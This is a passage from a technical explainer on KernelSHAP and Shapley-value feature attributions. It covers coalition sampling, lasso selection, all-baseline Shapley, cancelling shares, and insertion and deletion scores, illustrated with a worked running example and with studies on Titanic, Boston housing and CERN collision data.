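The regression can also fit the model poorly while the shares are exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, the fitted function gives 3 for the coalition {1}, while the model gives 0. A large regression error means that the model is far from additive between this baseline and this target. Errors in the shares come instead from leaving coalitions out or from regularisation, which penalises large coefficients or sets some of them to zero.

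### Sampling the coalitions

With more than a few features, KernelSHAP has to estimate the shares from only some of the coalitions. According to the SHAP documentation, the software by default evaluates 2d + 2,048 coalitions for each prediction, where d is the number of features. Eleven features have 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, so the default of 2,070 covers them all. Twelve features have 4,094, and the default of 2,072 covers about half.

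The software takes the smallest and largest coalitions first. PlexusOne says its version of KernelSHAP, written in the programming language Go, first lists every coalition of the smallest sizes, then uses the rest of its budget on random coalitions drawn with probabilities based on the Shapley kernel. It evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, which pairs small coalitions with large ones.

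This order makes sense because the smallest and largest coalitions carry so much of the weight. The coalitions of size s have a combined weight of (d − 1) / [s(d − s)]. With 30 features, the 60 coalitions that contain either one feature or 29 carry 26% of the total weight, but listing them takes only 3% of the default budget of 2,108. The documentation of Alibi, another package that includes the method, explains the weights intuitively by saying that we learn most about a feature by removing it alone or by removing everything else.

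It is still risky to use only the small coalitions or only the large ones. In the running example, fitting only the three coalitions of one feature gives shares of (2, 2, 4), and fitting only the three coalitions of two features gives (4, 4, 0). The correct shares, (3, 3, 2), lie halfway between, because the small coalitions miss the joint effect of features 1 and 2 while the large ones overstate it.

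Both wrong answers add up to 8, since the constraint fixes the total whichever coalitions we use. PlexusOne's example program ends by checking that the shares have the correct total. This can reveal a programming error, but it can't show whether the sample of coalitions was large enough. Work from 2020 onwards measures and reduces the sampling error.

Large problems require sampling. Van Batenburg used KernelSHAP to explain why an image classifier recognised a picture of an acoustic guitar. An exact calculation would have taken at least 300 years, and the approximation took about ten minutes.

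### Optional feature selection

The software can also use a debiased lasso to restrict the explanation to a few features. The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, and debiasing corrects for this, for example by refitting those features without the penalty.

This selection can reduce noise when the model uses few of its features. If the sample contains 2,000 coalitions and the model has 1,000 features, a regression on all of them spreads random errors over hundreds of features that have no effect. But a feature with a small effect may also get zero, and the constraint then adds its credit to other features. If the selection kept only features 1 and 2 in the running example, their shares would be 4 and 4, which would include the 2 units that belong to feature 3.

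An older default, now deprecated, selected features only if the sample covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to keep the top ten features. If there are 30 features, at least 20 of them therefore get a share of zero by default, even if the model uses all 30. With 11 features, the default budget covers every coalition, but the selection still leaves one feature out. Anyone who wants the Shapley values themselves has to turn the selection off.

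### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee first tested how many model outputs KernelSHAP needs. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They compared KernelSHAP (with the debiased lasso) to LIME and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. For each number of model outputs, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range of the estimates.

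KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer outputs than the sampling method, particularly with the lasso. One reason is that the regression uses each output to estimate all the shares jointly, whereas the sampling method runs separate rounds for each feature. LIME's results converged to different values. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME's weights changed the size of some shares for the tree with 100 features and reversed the sign of some for the tree with 10.

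These were favourable tests. A lasso works best on models like the tree that uses 3 of 100 features. The tree with 10 features has only 1,024 coalitions, so 1,024 outputs are enough to compute its exact Shapley values. With two trees and one input for each, the experiment showed that the regression could save computation, but not how much it would save on other models.

The next test asked whether the shares match human judgement. Lundberg and Lee recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide credit in two simple stories:

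- A sickness score is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people explained a score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms. Against a healthy baseline, the Shapley values are 1 and 1.
- Three men answer questions, and their profit in dollars is the highest number that any of them gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit is $5. Fifty-two people divided it. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

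Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer in each story with the shares each explanation method assigned, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The NIPS reviewer objected that the stories favoured SHAP and described a case where people's answers might differ from the Shapley values. Suppose one unit in an image network gives a positive output when it detects a pattern and zero when it doesn't. If the output is zero, a person might give every pixel zero importance. The Shapley values might instead be positive for pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the rest, and two short stories about arithmetic don't show which answer is better.

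The last experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee used each explanation method to choose which 20% of the pixels to erase from an image of an 8 to try to make the network classify it as a 3. They measured the change in the log odds over 20 random images. KernelSHAP and a newer version of DeepLIFT, whose shares were closer to the Shapley values, outperformed the original DeepLIFT.

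In the May version, they left LIME out of this comparison because it normally works on patches of an image rather than on single pixels. The reviewer pointed out that they could have isolated the effect of the Shapley kernel by running their own program with LIME's weights. The reviewer also asked for guidance on running time and on how many model outputs a user needs.

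## 2019: from one baseline to every training point

The 2017 regression computes the Shapley values of whatever game the user gives it, so it doesn't determine the baseline. In practice, KernelSHAP users supply a set of background data, and the software averages the model's outputs over all of it. Three papers that first appeared in 2019 explained what this average means, and one of them later named the version that uses every training point.

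In a paper first circulated in August 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi compared methods that are all justified by citing Shapley's theorem but give different explanations for the same prediction. Alongside baseline Shapley, they defined random baseline Shapley, which averages the baseline Shapley value over baselines drawn from a probability distribution. They found that the random version was already implicit in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper.

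In parallel work, Merrick and Taly set up a separate game for each comparison input and then averaged the resulting Shapley values. They showed that KernelSHAP, Quantitative Input Influence, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method all compute such an average and differ only in how much weight they give each comparison input.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, proposed a method that builds no hybrid points. A coalition's value is the mean prediction for the people in the data who resemble the target on the features in the coalition. In a version dated September 2020, they compare this method with "all baseline Shapley", or ABS, in which every person in the data serves once as the baseline:

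ABSᵢ(t) = (1/n) Σ φᵢ(t, b)

The sum runs over the n training points b, and φᵢ(t, b) is feature i's baseline Shapley value for target t and baseline b. ABS is therefore random baseline Shapley where each training point is the baseline with probability 1/n. KernelSHAP computes ABS exactly if the background data are the whole training set and the regression covers every coalition.

### Averaging explanations or averaging outputs

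With n baselines, averaging n separate explanations gives the same result as averaging the n model outputs for each coalition and then computing a single explanation.

To prove this, let v_b(S) be the model's output at the hybrid point for baseline b, and let v̄(S) be its average over all the baselines. The Shapley formula multiplies each marginal contribution by a weight w(s) = s! (d − s − 1)! / d!, which doesn't depend on the baseline. So

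φᵢ(v̄) = Σ_S w(s) × [ v̄(S ∪ {i}) − v̄(S) ]

= Σ_S w(s) × (1/n) Σ_b [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ]

= (1/n) Σ_b Σ_S w(s) × [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ]

= (1/n) Σ_b φᵢ(v_b)

The proof only changes the order of two sums. Merrick and Taly derive the result for any distribution of baselines, using the additivity and rescaling of Shapley values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove it again using orderings of features instead of coalitions.

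In the running example, the model is x₁x₂ + 2x₃, the target is (2, 3, 1), and we now treat the three baselines (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 3) as the whole training set. Their separate explanations were (3, 3, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (−5, 3, −4), and the average is (0, 3, 0). For the other route, we average the outputs:

| Coalition | Outputs for the three baselines | Average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 14 | 5 |
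| {1} | 0, 2, 10 | 4 |
| {2} | 0, 3, 18 | 7 |
| {3} | 2, 3, 10 | 5 |
| {1, 2} | 6, 6, 12 | 8 |
| {1, 3} | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 2, 5, 14 | 7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

The Shapley formula with these averages gives

φ₁ = ⅓(4 − 5) + ⅙(8 − 7) + ⅙(4 − 5) + ⅓(8 − 7) = 0

φ₂ = ⅓(7 − 5) + ⅙(8 − 4) + ⅙(7 − 5) + ⅓(8 − 4) = 3

Adding feature 3 to any coalition leaves the average unchanged, so φ₃ = 0. The Shapley values add up to 3, which is the target's output of 8 minus the mean prediction of 5.

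A single regression on the averages must give the same answer, because the Shapley kernel works for any value function. To compare features 1 and 2, we add each to T, first with T empty and then with T = {3}. The difference is 4 − 7 = −3 both times, so φ₁ is 3 less than φ₂. For features 1 and 3, we use the empty set and {2}. The differences are 4 − 5 = −1 and 8 − 7 = 1, which average to zero, so φ₁ = φ₃. The shares must add up to 3, so they are (0, 3, 0).

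Herren and colleagues show the same thing with matrices. Their solution multiplies the list of outputs by a fixed matrix and then adds an equal part of the total to each share. Averaging before or after this calculation gives the same result. For the same reason, the order doesn't matter when we fit the regression to a sample of coalitions, as long as we use the same sample for every baseline. The order can matter with feature selection, because the lasso may keep different features for different baselines.

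The single regression saves little work, since the model still has to run on the hybrid points for every baseline.

### The mean as a single baseline

In the running example, averaging the baselines themselves and using the result as a single baseline gives different shares from ABS, and a different total. The mean baseline is (5/3, 1, 1), and the model's output there is 11/3. The shares are (2/3, 11/3, 0), which add up to 13/3, while ABS gives (0, 3, 0), which adds up to 3.

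For a linear model, the shortcut is exact. If feature i has coefficient βᵢ, its share against baseline b is βᵢ(tᵢ − bᵢ). The average over all baselines is βᵢ(tᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the mean of feature i. This equals the share against the mean baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi state the agreement for linear models with independent features, but independence is needed only for the conditional approach, which they include in the comparison.

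The running example is not linear, because it multiplies features 1 and 2. Against a single baseline, feature 1 gets (t₁ − b₁)(t₂ + b₂)/2. Averaging this over the baselines gives

ABS₁ = [ (t₁ − m₁)(t₂ + m₂) − c ] / 2

where c is the covariance of features 1 and 2, the mean of b₁b₂ less the product of the two means. Here c = 3 − 5/3 = 4/3. The mean baseline leaves c out, so it gives feature 1 an extra 2/3, and it does the same for feature 2. A row of means can't record that high values of feature 1 go with high values of feature 2.

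The two methods can also disagree when the features don't interact, if the model is nonlinear. Herren and colleagues test a model that contains the term 1.5|x₂| on a target with x₂ = 1. Against a baseline of zero, x₂ gets a share of 1.5. Against baselines from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, it gets only 0.31, because the average absolute value of x₂ in those baselines is about 0.8, close to the target's 1.

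Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version of Deep SHAP, a faster method for neural networks, used the mean input as its single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead average the attributions over many baselines, and argue that using the mean is correct only for linear models.

### The case for using every training point

The main attraction of ABS is that users don't have to defend a particular baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest random baselines when no single baseline is compelling, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee call the training data a natural and interpretable choice. Most of the axioms also still hold after averaging. A feature that doesn't affect the model's output gets zero against every baseline, so its average is zero too. Symmetry is weaker, because two features that are interchangeable in the model are guaranteed equal shares only if their target values are equal and they are also interchangeable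 in the background data.

ABS also avoids the error that comes from sampling baselines. Merrick and Taly show how to measure this error. Each of N randomly drawn baselines gives one share for a feature, and the estimate is the mean of these shares. A 95% confidence interval is therefore

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the N shares) / √N

They tried this on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals at 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012. With 100 random baselines, the hour's share was −10, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the whole test set as baselines, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. KernelSHAP's software warned users who supplied more than 100 baselines.

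The same formula can also account for the error from sampling feature orders, if we draw new orders for each baseline. This works for any unbiased estimate of the Shapley values. In 2019 Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that KernelSHAP's regression on sampled coalitions was unbiased, although their experiments showed no sign of bias.

ABS needs no such interval to describe the training set, because it uses every training point. But the training set is usually a sample from a larger population, so the average over that population is still uncertain. In the running example, feature 1's shares of 3, 2 and −5 have a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the formula gives 0 ± 4.9. Three points are too few for this interval to be accurate, and clearly too few to estimate the population average well.

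Another argument for ABS is that it makes every comparison with a real data point. Mase and colleagues use data on the passengers of the Titanic, where the mean passenger has a fractional ticket class. In the explanation they examined in detail, unrealistic inputs contributed much less to ABS than to the shares from the mean baseline. But hybrid points can still be unrealistic when the baselines are real. For example, combining one person's graduation date with another's birth date may produce someone who graduated before being born.

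Finally, all explanations from the same training set start from the mean prediction, which is 5 in the running example. This makes the explanations of two targets easy to compare, and most readers can understand a comparison with the average prediction.

### Shares that cancel

In the running example, ABS gives features 1 and 3 a share of zero, although each has a nonzero share against every baseline:

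| Feature | Shares against the three baselines | ABS | Mean size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, −5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, −4 | 0 | 2.67 |

If we ignore the signs, feature 1 has the largest effect of the three. The model uses both feature 1 and feature 3, but their average shares are zero for different reasons. The model adds 2x₃, and the target's value of 1 equals the mean of feature 3, so the target is average on that feature. The target's value of feature 1 is not the mean, and that feature's average share is zero only because the interaction with feature 2 makes the positive and negative shares cancel.

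The bicycle model shows the same effect on real data. The hour's share, averaged over the whole test set, is only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet Merrick and Taly found that the hour has the largest absolute share against more than 60% of the baselines. The interval from 100 baselines implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals for the hour's shares.

They therefore recommend checking the spread of the shares, by plotting them or by reporting a statistic such as the variance or the interquartile range, before relying on the mean. They also group the baselines with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups with similar values. Here the items are the explanations, so each group contains baselines against which the prediction has a similar explanation. These are the five groups for the bicycle prediction:

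| Proportion of baselines | Mean prediction | Share of the hour | Share of the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| All | 151 | 3 | 47 |

Compared with quiet hours, 9 p.m. adds 140 rentals, and compared with the busiest group, it subtracts 247. Both facts are useful to someone running a rental business, but the overall average of 3 doesn't show them.

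Averaging can also hide a strong effect that appears against only a few baselines. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that a well-educated person was unlikely to earn more than $50,000 a year. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Capital gains had an average share of −0.03, but its share was −0.70 against one group of baselines, which made up 4.4% of the total and had a mean prediction of 0.99. Another 55% of the baselines had predictions about as low as the person's own, and against them every feature's share was close to zero, which pulled the average toward zero.

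Grouping involves arbitrary choices, such as the number of groups, which Merrick and Taly set to five without a firm reason. The number can range from one, which gives the plain average, to the number of baselines, which gives a separate explanation for each. Groups of similar explanations may also be hard to describe in words. In the running example, two groups are enough. The explanations for the first two baselines average (2.5, 3, 2), and the explanation for the third is (−5, 3, −4).

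### Why ABS values average to zero over the training set

Signs also cancel when we average the explanations of many targets. If the target and the baseline change places, every baseline Shapley value changes sign:

φᵢ(b, t) = −φᵢ(t, b)

Let S be any coalition without feature i, and let R be the set of features that are neither in S nor i itself. After the exchange, the features in S have b's values and those in R have t's values. When feature i joins S, it switches from t's value to b's value. In the original game, feature i makes the opposite switch when it joins R, with the other features at the same values, so the two contributions are equal in size and opposite in sign. They also have the same weight, because R has d − s − 1 members, and replacing s with d − s − 1 in s! (d − s − 1)! / d! only swaps the two factorials. Each term in one sum is therefore the negative of a term in the other.

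Now let every training point be the target in turn. Every pair of points appears twice, once in each direction, and the two shares cancel. A point compared with itself gets zero. For each feature, then, the ABS values of all the training points add up to zero. The three training points in the running example show this:

| Target | f(t) − 5 | ABS₁ | ABS₂ | ABS₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −5 | −3/2 | −3/2 | −2 |
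| (1, 1, 0) | −4 | −4/3 | −2/3 | −2 |
| (4, 2, 3) | 9 | 17/6 | 13/6 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This happens for every model and every training set, so the average signed share can't be used to tell which features matter overall. To rank them, analysts have to remove the signs first, for example by averaging the absolute values.

Mase and colleagues instead use a squared version of ABS, which divides the mean of (f(t) − f(b))² among the features. For the target (2, 3, 1), the differences are 8, 7 and −6, so the mean square is about 49.7. The squared difference between the target's output and the mean prediction is only 9. The other 40.7 is the variance of the predictions over the training set, so this version mixes how far the target's prediction is from the average with how much the predictions for the training points differ among themselves.

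### The training set is a choice of population

Using every training point as a baseline avoids choosing among the points, but the explanation still depends on how someone chose the training set. Suppose the row (0, 0, 0) appears twice in the running example, as it might if a developer duplicated rare cases to help the model learn them. Even if the model stays the same, the explanation changes from (0, 3, 0) to (0.75, 3, 0.5).

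In a more extreme case, Herren and colleagues explain a linear model with coefficients of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 at the target (1, 1, 1). When the baselines are centred on zero, each feature's share equals its coefficient. When they are centred on the target, all three shares are zero, because the target is then the average case.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee use a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years, and their target is an older man. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex dominate the explanation. When he is compared with other men over 60, his sex has no effect, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more. A doctor advising him would probably prefer the second comparison, since he can't change his age. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest grouping the data by features such as age and sex, and using the group nearest to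 the target as background data. These groups have plain descriptions, such as "older men", unlike groups of similar explanations.

The right baselines often depend on what someone asks about a decision. Merrick and Taly studied a model that gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28 for the risk of default, high enough for rejection. With all applications as baselines, the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, while those for the credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each rounded to zero. With only accepted applications as baselines, the accounts had 0.11 and the other three had 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. If the borrower asks why other people got a loan, the second explanation is the relevant one, because comparisons with other rejected applicants dilute the first.

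Sometimes a single baseline fits the question better than any average. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) consider decisions that depend on whether the model's output is above a threshold. They want the explanation to start at the threshold, and object that averaging over the data doesn't let the user choose that starting point. If the threshold in the running example were 6, the decision-maker would want to know what took the target from 6 to 8, but ABS explains the difference between 5 and 8.

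Many inputs can give an output exactly at the threshold. To choose one, Izzo and colleagues set every feature that raises the output to the same percentile of its distribution, such as the 60th, and every feature that lowers it to the opposite percentile, here the 40th. They adjust the percentile until the output reaches the threshold. This is simple for a network with a single layer, but for deeper networks the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The resulting baseline also may not resemble any real case, so the method lacks one of the advantages of ABS.

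### Whole rows or separate features

In the hiring example, taking the absent features' values from whole rows of the data gave different shares than drawing each value separately. ABS uses whole rows, so the absent features keep the relationships they have with one another in the data.

In the running example, this matters for the empty coalition and for {3}, which leave both feature 1 and feature 2 absent. The product of these two features averages (0 + 1 + 8)/3 = 3 over whole rows, but 5/3 × 1 = 5/3 if we draw each feature separately. The mean prediction then falls from 5 to 11/3, and the shares become (2/3, 11/3, 0). The mean baseline gives the same shares because this model is linear in each feature when we hold the others fixed, so averaging its predictions over separate draws gives the same result as using the feature means.

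Sundararajan and Najmi use a smaller example. The model is x₁x₂, the target is (1, 1), and half of the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If baselines are drawn as whole rows, the mean prediction is 0.5 and each feature gets 0.25. If each feature is drawn separately, the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data, become as common as the other two. The mean prediction is then 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375.

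ABS breaks the relationships between absent and present features but no others, so Mase and colleagues are only partly right when they describe it as assuming that the features are independent. For the coalition {1}, for instance, feature 1 has the target's value of 2, and features 2 and 3 take their values from each of the three rows in turn, including the row where feature 1 is 4. The conditional approach would give more weight to rows where feature 1 is close to 2, so it can give different shares from ABS even when every training point serves as a baseline.

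## 2020 to 2023: what different baselines gave on real data

In the running example, ABS and the mean baseline explained the same prediction differently. In 2020, Mase and colleagues compared the two on real data, along with their own method, cohort Shapley, which averages the predictions for real people similar to the target instead of building hybrid points. It gives a feature a large share if narrowing the group to people similar to the target on that feature changes the average prediction a lot.

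### The Titanic passengers

The first data set covers 1,045 passengers of the Titanic. Mase and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that estimates each passenger's chance of survival from six features: ticket class, sex, age, fare, and two counts of family members on board. For cohort Shapley, they treated two passengers as similar on age or fare if their values differed by less than a tenth of the feature's range, and as similar on any of the other four features only if their values were the same.

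ABS and the mean baseline gave nearly the same shares, probably because a logistic regression is close to linear over much of its range, and the two methods agree exactly for a linear model. Cohort Shapley differed more. For passengers with very high or very low predictions, it gave the fare a substantial share and reduced the share of sex, while the mean baseline gave the fare little. A passenger who paid a high fare usually travelled first class, so narrowing the group by fare changes the average prediction even if the model makes little direct use of the fare.

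ABS and the mean baseline may not agree on other data. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) compared several choices of baseline on German credit data. Results from the zero and mean baselines usually conflicted with those from all the other methods, including SHAP with varying baselines.

### Boston area 205

The second data set describes 506 areas around Boston with 13 features, such as the crime rate and the average number of rooms per home. Mase and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the typical house price in each area. They examined area 205 in detail because some of the hybrid points that combine it with the mean baseline lie far from any real area. Many other areas have the same problem.

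The model predicts a price of 28.38 for area 205 and 13.43 for the mean baseline, and baseline Shapley divides the difference of 14.95 among the features. The crime rate gets the largest share, the number of rooms and a measure of the residents' social status also get large shares, and the other features get little. In cohort Shapley, the number of rooms, the proportion of large building lots and the residents' social status matter most, and the crime rate is among the least important features.

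Mase and colleagues traced the large share for crime to a hybrid point that combines the mean crime rate with values from area 205. The model predicts a price of only 14.17 for this point, almost as low as for the mean baseline, so replacing the mean crime rate with area 205's rate seems to raise the price sharply. But the training data contain nothing like this hybrid point, so the model is extrapolating and its prediction may be badly wrong.

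This diagnosis is plausible, but one hybrid point can't explain the whole share. With 13 features, the change in output from adding crime to any one coalition has a weight of at most 1/13, so the model must predict similarly low prices at many other hybrid points with the mean crime rate.

ABS can produce such points even when every baseline is a real area. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, return to the Boston data and plot crime against the proportion of large lots. Some areas have a lot of crime and others have many large lots, but no area has both. If the target has many large lots and a baseline has a high crime rate, ABS will combine the two in some of its hybrid points.

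Cohort Shapley avoids this problem because it averages only predictions for real areas. But it gives a large share of the credit to the proportion of large lots, which the model hardly uses. The later dispute over conditional methods is partly about whether an explanation should do this.

### How often mixed inputs resemble real ones

Mase and colleagues also tested how often mixing feature values produces a realistic input. They drew each feature separately from its distribution in the data and called the resulting point realistic if at least one real case was similar to it on every feature. For comparison, they held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the real cases and checked how many of those had a similar case among the rest. They averaged the results over 100 runs. With a distance threshold of 0.2, the proportions of realistic points were:

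| Data set | Held-out real cases | Features drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 90–96% | 86% |
| Boston | over 90% | about 13% |

Part of the gap between the two data sets comes from the number of features, because a point has to match a real case on 13 features for Boston and only six for the Titanic. Boston's features are also more strongly related to one another, so drawing them separately often produces combinations that no real area has.

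These figures don't directly measure ABS, which takes all the absent features from the same row. A hybrid point in ABS mixes values from only two areas, the target and one baseline, while a point in this test can mix values from 13 areas. The proportion of realistic points on the Boston data is therefore probably higher than 13% for ABS, but we can't tell from this test how much higher.

In a separate analysis, Mase and colleagues split each feature's share for the first passenger in the Titanic data into a part from realistic points and a part from unrealistic ones. They found that unrealistic points matter less in ABS than with the mean baseline. One reason is that the mean passenger is partly male and partly female, so the half of the 64 hybrid points that take their sex from this passenger can't match anyone exactly.

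The unrealistic points did little harm here, because sex and ticket class would remain this passenger's two most important features even if the contributions from those points went to other features. But this is only one passenger, and the Titanic data are an easy case because even separate draws usually give realistic points. In the same analysis of Boston area 205, a substantial part of the mean baseline's shares came from unrealistic points, but Mase and colleagues don't report how ABS compares there.

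### Squared ABS and the factor of two

Mase and colleagues use squared ABS for whole data sets, where ordinary ABS values average to zero. For each baseline b, the value of a coalition is

[v_b(S) − f(b)]²

where v_b(S) is again the model's output at the hybrid point. Averaging this over all baselines gives the value function for squared ABS.

In the running example, with target (2, 3, 1) and the three training points as baselines, the averages are:

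| Coalition | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| {1} | 5.67 |
| {2} | 6.67 |
| {3} | 8 |
| {1, 2} | 21.67 |
| {1, 3} | 25.67 |
| {2, 3} | 6.67 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 49.67 |

The usual Shapley formula gives (21.67, 12.67, 15.33), compared with (0, 3, 0) for ordinary ABS. Features 1 and 3 no longer get zero, because squaring stops positive and negative changes in the output from cancelling. The shares are in squared units, so they don't measure how much a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They can still be negative, because adding a feature may bring the output closer to f(b).

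Mase and colleagues ranked the features in the Titanic data by averaging their squared Shapley values over all passengers. The importance estimates from ABS were nearly double those from cohort Shapley, mostly because the two methods divide different totals among the features.

Let m and σ² be the mean and variance of the predictions over the n training points. For a target t, squared cohort Shapley divides (f(t) − m)² among the features if nobody else is similar to t on every feature. The average of (f(t) − m)² over all targets is σ².

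Squared ABS divides the average of (f(t) − f(b))² over the baselines. We can write the difference inside the square as

f(t) − f(b) = [f(t) − m] − [f(b) − m]

Squaring this and averaging over all targets and all baselines gives

(1/n²) Σ_t Σ_b [f(t) − f(b)]²

= (1/n) Σ_t [f(t) − m]² + (1/n) Σ_b [f(b) − m]² − 2 × (average of f(t) − m) × (average of f(b) − m)

= σ² + σ² − 0

= 2σ²

The last term is zero because the predictions' deviations from their mean sum to zero. In the running example, the three training points have outputs of 0, 1 and 14. Their variance is 40.67, and the average squared difference over all nine pairs of target and baseline is 81.33.

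The total for squared ABS is therefore twice the variance for any model, but this doesn't mean that the features matter twice as much. Halving the shares puts them on the same scale as those from squared cohort Shapley. The halved shares may still differ from the cohort Shapley shares for individual features, because the two methods divide their totals differently.

Even with the mean baseline, sex and ticket class got larger squared shares than in cohort Shapley, and the family counts got smaller ones. Mase and colleagues say ABS exaggerates this tendency, but the factor of two alone would make the shares of sex and class look larger.

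### Scoring explanations by insertion and deletion

These comparisons show that the choice of baseline can change an explanation, but not which explanation is better. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted a numerical test from image classification. The original test replaces the pixels of an image in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the classification changes. For a model that predicts a quantity, the test works as follows:

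1. Rank the features by their shares, from the most positive to the most negative.
2. Start at the baseline and switch the features to the target's values one at a time, in that order. Record the model's output at the start and after each switch.
3. Draw a straight line from the first output to the last. The insertion score is the area between the recorded outputs and this line, counted as positive where the outputs lie above the line.
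4. For the deletion score, switch the features in the reverse order and count the area below the line as positive.

Higher scores are better on both tests. A good ranking raises the output early in the insertion test and lowers it early in the deletion test.

In the running example with the baseline (4, 2, 3), the shares are (−5, 3, −4), so the insertion order is 2, 3, 1. The outputs are 14, 18, 14 and 8, which add up to 54. The corresponding points on the straight line are 14, 12, 10 and 8, which add up to 44, so the insertion score is 10. In the reverse order, the outputs are 14, 10, 6 and 8. They add up to 38, so the deletion score is 6.

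### Three baseline policies on collision data

Hama and colleagues applied the test to data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each row describes a collision that produced two electrons (or positrons, which have the opposite charge). The task is to predict the pair's invariant mass from 16 features, such as energy, momentum and charge. The masses range from 2 to 110 GeV, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass.

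They trained a neural network on 79,931 collisions and explained its predictions for 2,000 others. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, so they could run KernelSHAP on all of them, without any sampling error. They chose a single baseline for each target in three ways:

- Counterfactual: a nearby collision that differs from the target on all 16 features. Among the 20 nearest, they chose the one whose prediction differed most from the target's.
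- Random pairs: another collision chosen at random.
- Average: the mean of every feature. This baseline is physically impossible, because its charges are close to zero and a real electron or positron has a charge of −1 or +1.

The counterfactual policy resembles a proposal in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) to choose background data that fits the contrastive question the user wants to answer.

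The average scores, in GeV, were:

| Baseline policy | KernelSHAP, insertion | KernelSHAP, deletion | Random order, insertion | Random order, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 18.5 | 16.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Random pairs | 30.4 | 11.8 | 3.8 | −3.8 |
| Average | 23.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | −4.3 |

KernelSHAP had the highest average score of the six explanation methods in every comparison. Integrated gradients, which is much faster, came close. So for a fixed baseline, KernelSHAP was good at finding the features that moved the model's output.

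The insertion and deletion scores rank the baseline policies differently. Random pairs have the highest insertion score, and the counterfactual policy has the highest deletion score. Hama and colleagues suggest adding the two scores as a natural tiebreaker, since a random order has an expected sum of zero. The sum puts random pairs first at 42.2, ahead of the counterfactual policy at 35.3 and the average at 31.1.

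But random pairs can produce very unrealistic inputs. Only eight of the 16 features are independent, and the others can be calculated from them. For example, the square of an electron's transverse momentum must equal the sum of the squares of two other momentum features. A hybrid point that takes these features from different collisions can violate this equation.

One random pair had an insertion score above 150 GeV and a deletion score near zero. The insertion score is an area, not a single predicted mass, so we can't compare it directly with the 110 GeV limit in the data. Hama and colleagues found that the high score came from the model's extremely large response to artificial inputs on the path between the two collisions. KernelSHAP had correctly identified the features that caused this response. The explanation therefore scored very well because it led to a combination of values on which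 the model behaves strangely, and this pair helped raise its policy's average.

The distribution of the model's outputs also affects the scores. The predicted masses are never negative and have a long upper tail, so there is more room above the line than below it. This makes high insertion scores easier to reach than high deletion scores, whichever features an explanation ranks first.

### Why the scores can't choose a baseline

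Both scores use the same baseline as the explanation. Changing the baseline changes both the shares and the path the test follows, so scores for different baselines measure success at different tasks. In the running example, the baseline (4, 2, 3) gave scores of 10 and 6. With the zero baseline, the shares are (3, 3, 2), the insertion score is −2 and the deletion score is 4. Both explanations are exact, and −2 is the highest insertion score that any order of the features can give with the zero baseline.

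The scores also depend on the shares only through the ranking of the features, and even exact Shapley values may not give the best ranking. With the zero baseline, switching feature 1, then 3, then 2 gives a deletion score of 6, while the order based on Shapley values gives 4. Each test follows one path from baseline to target, whereas the Shapley value averages over all such paths. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order gives the highest insertion score if the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, as in logistic regression.

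It isn't obvious how to apply the test to ABS, because ABS averages over many baselines and each test path has to start from a single one. Hama and colleagues tested only single baselines.

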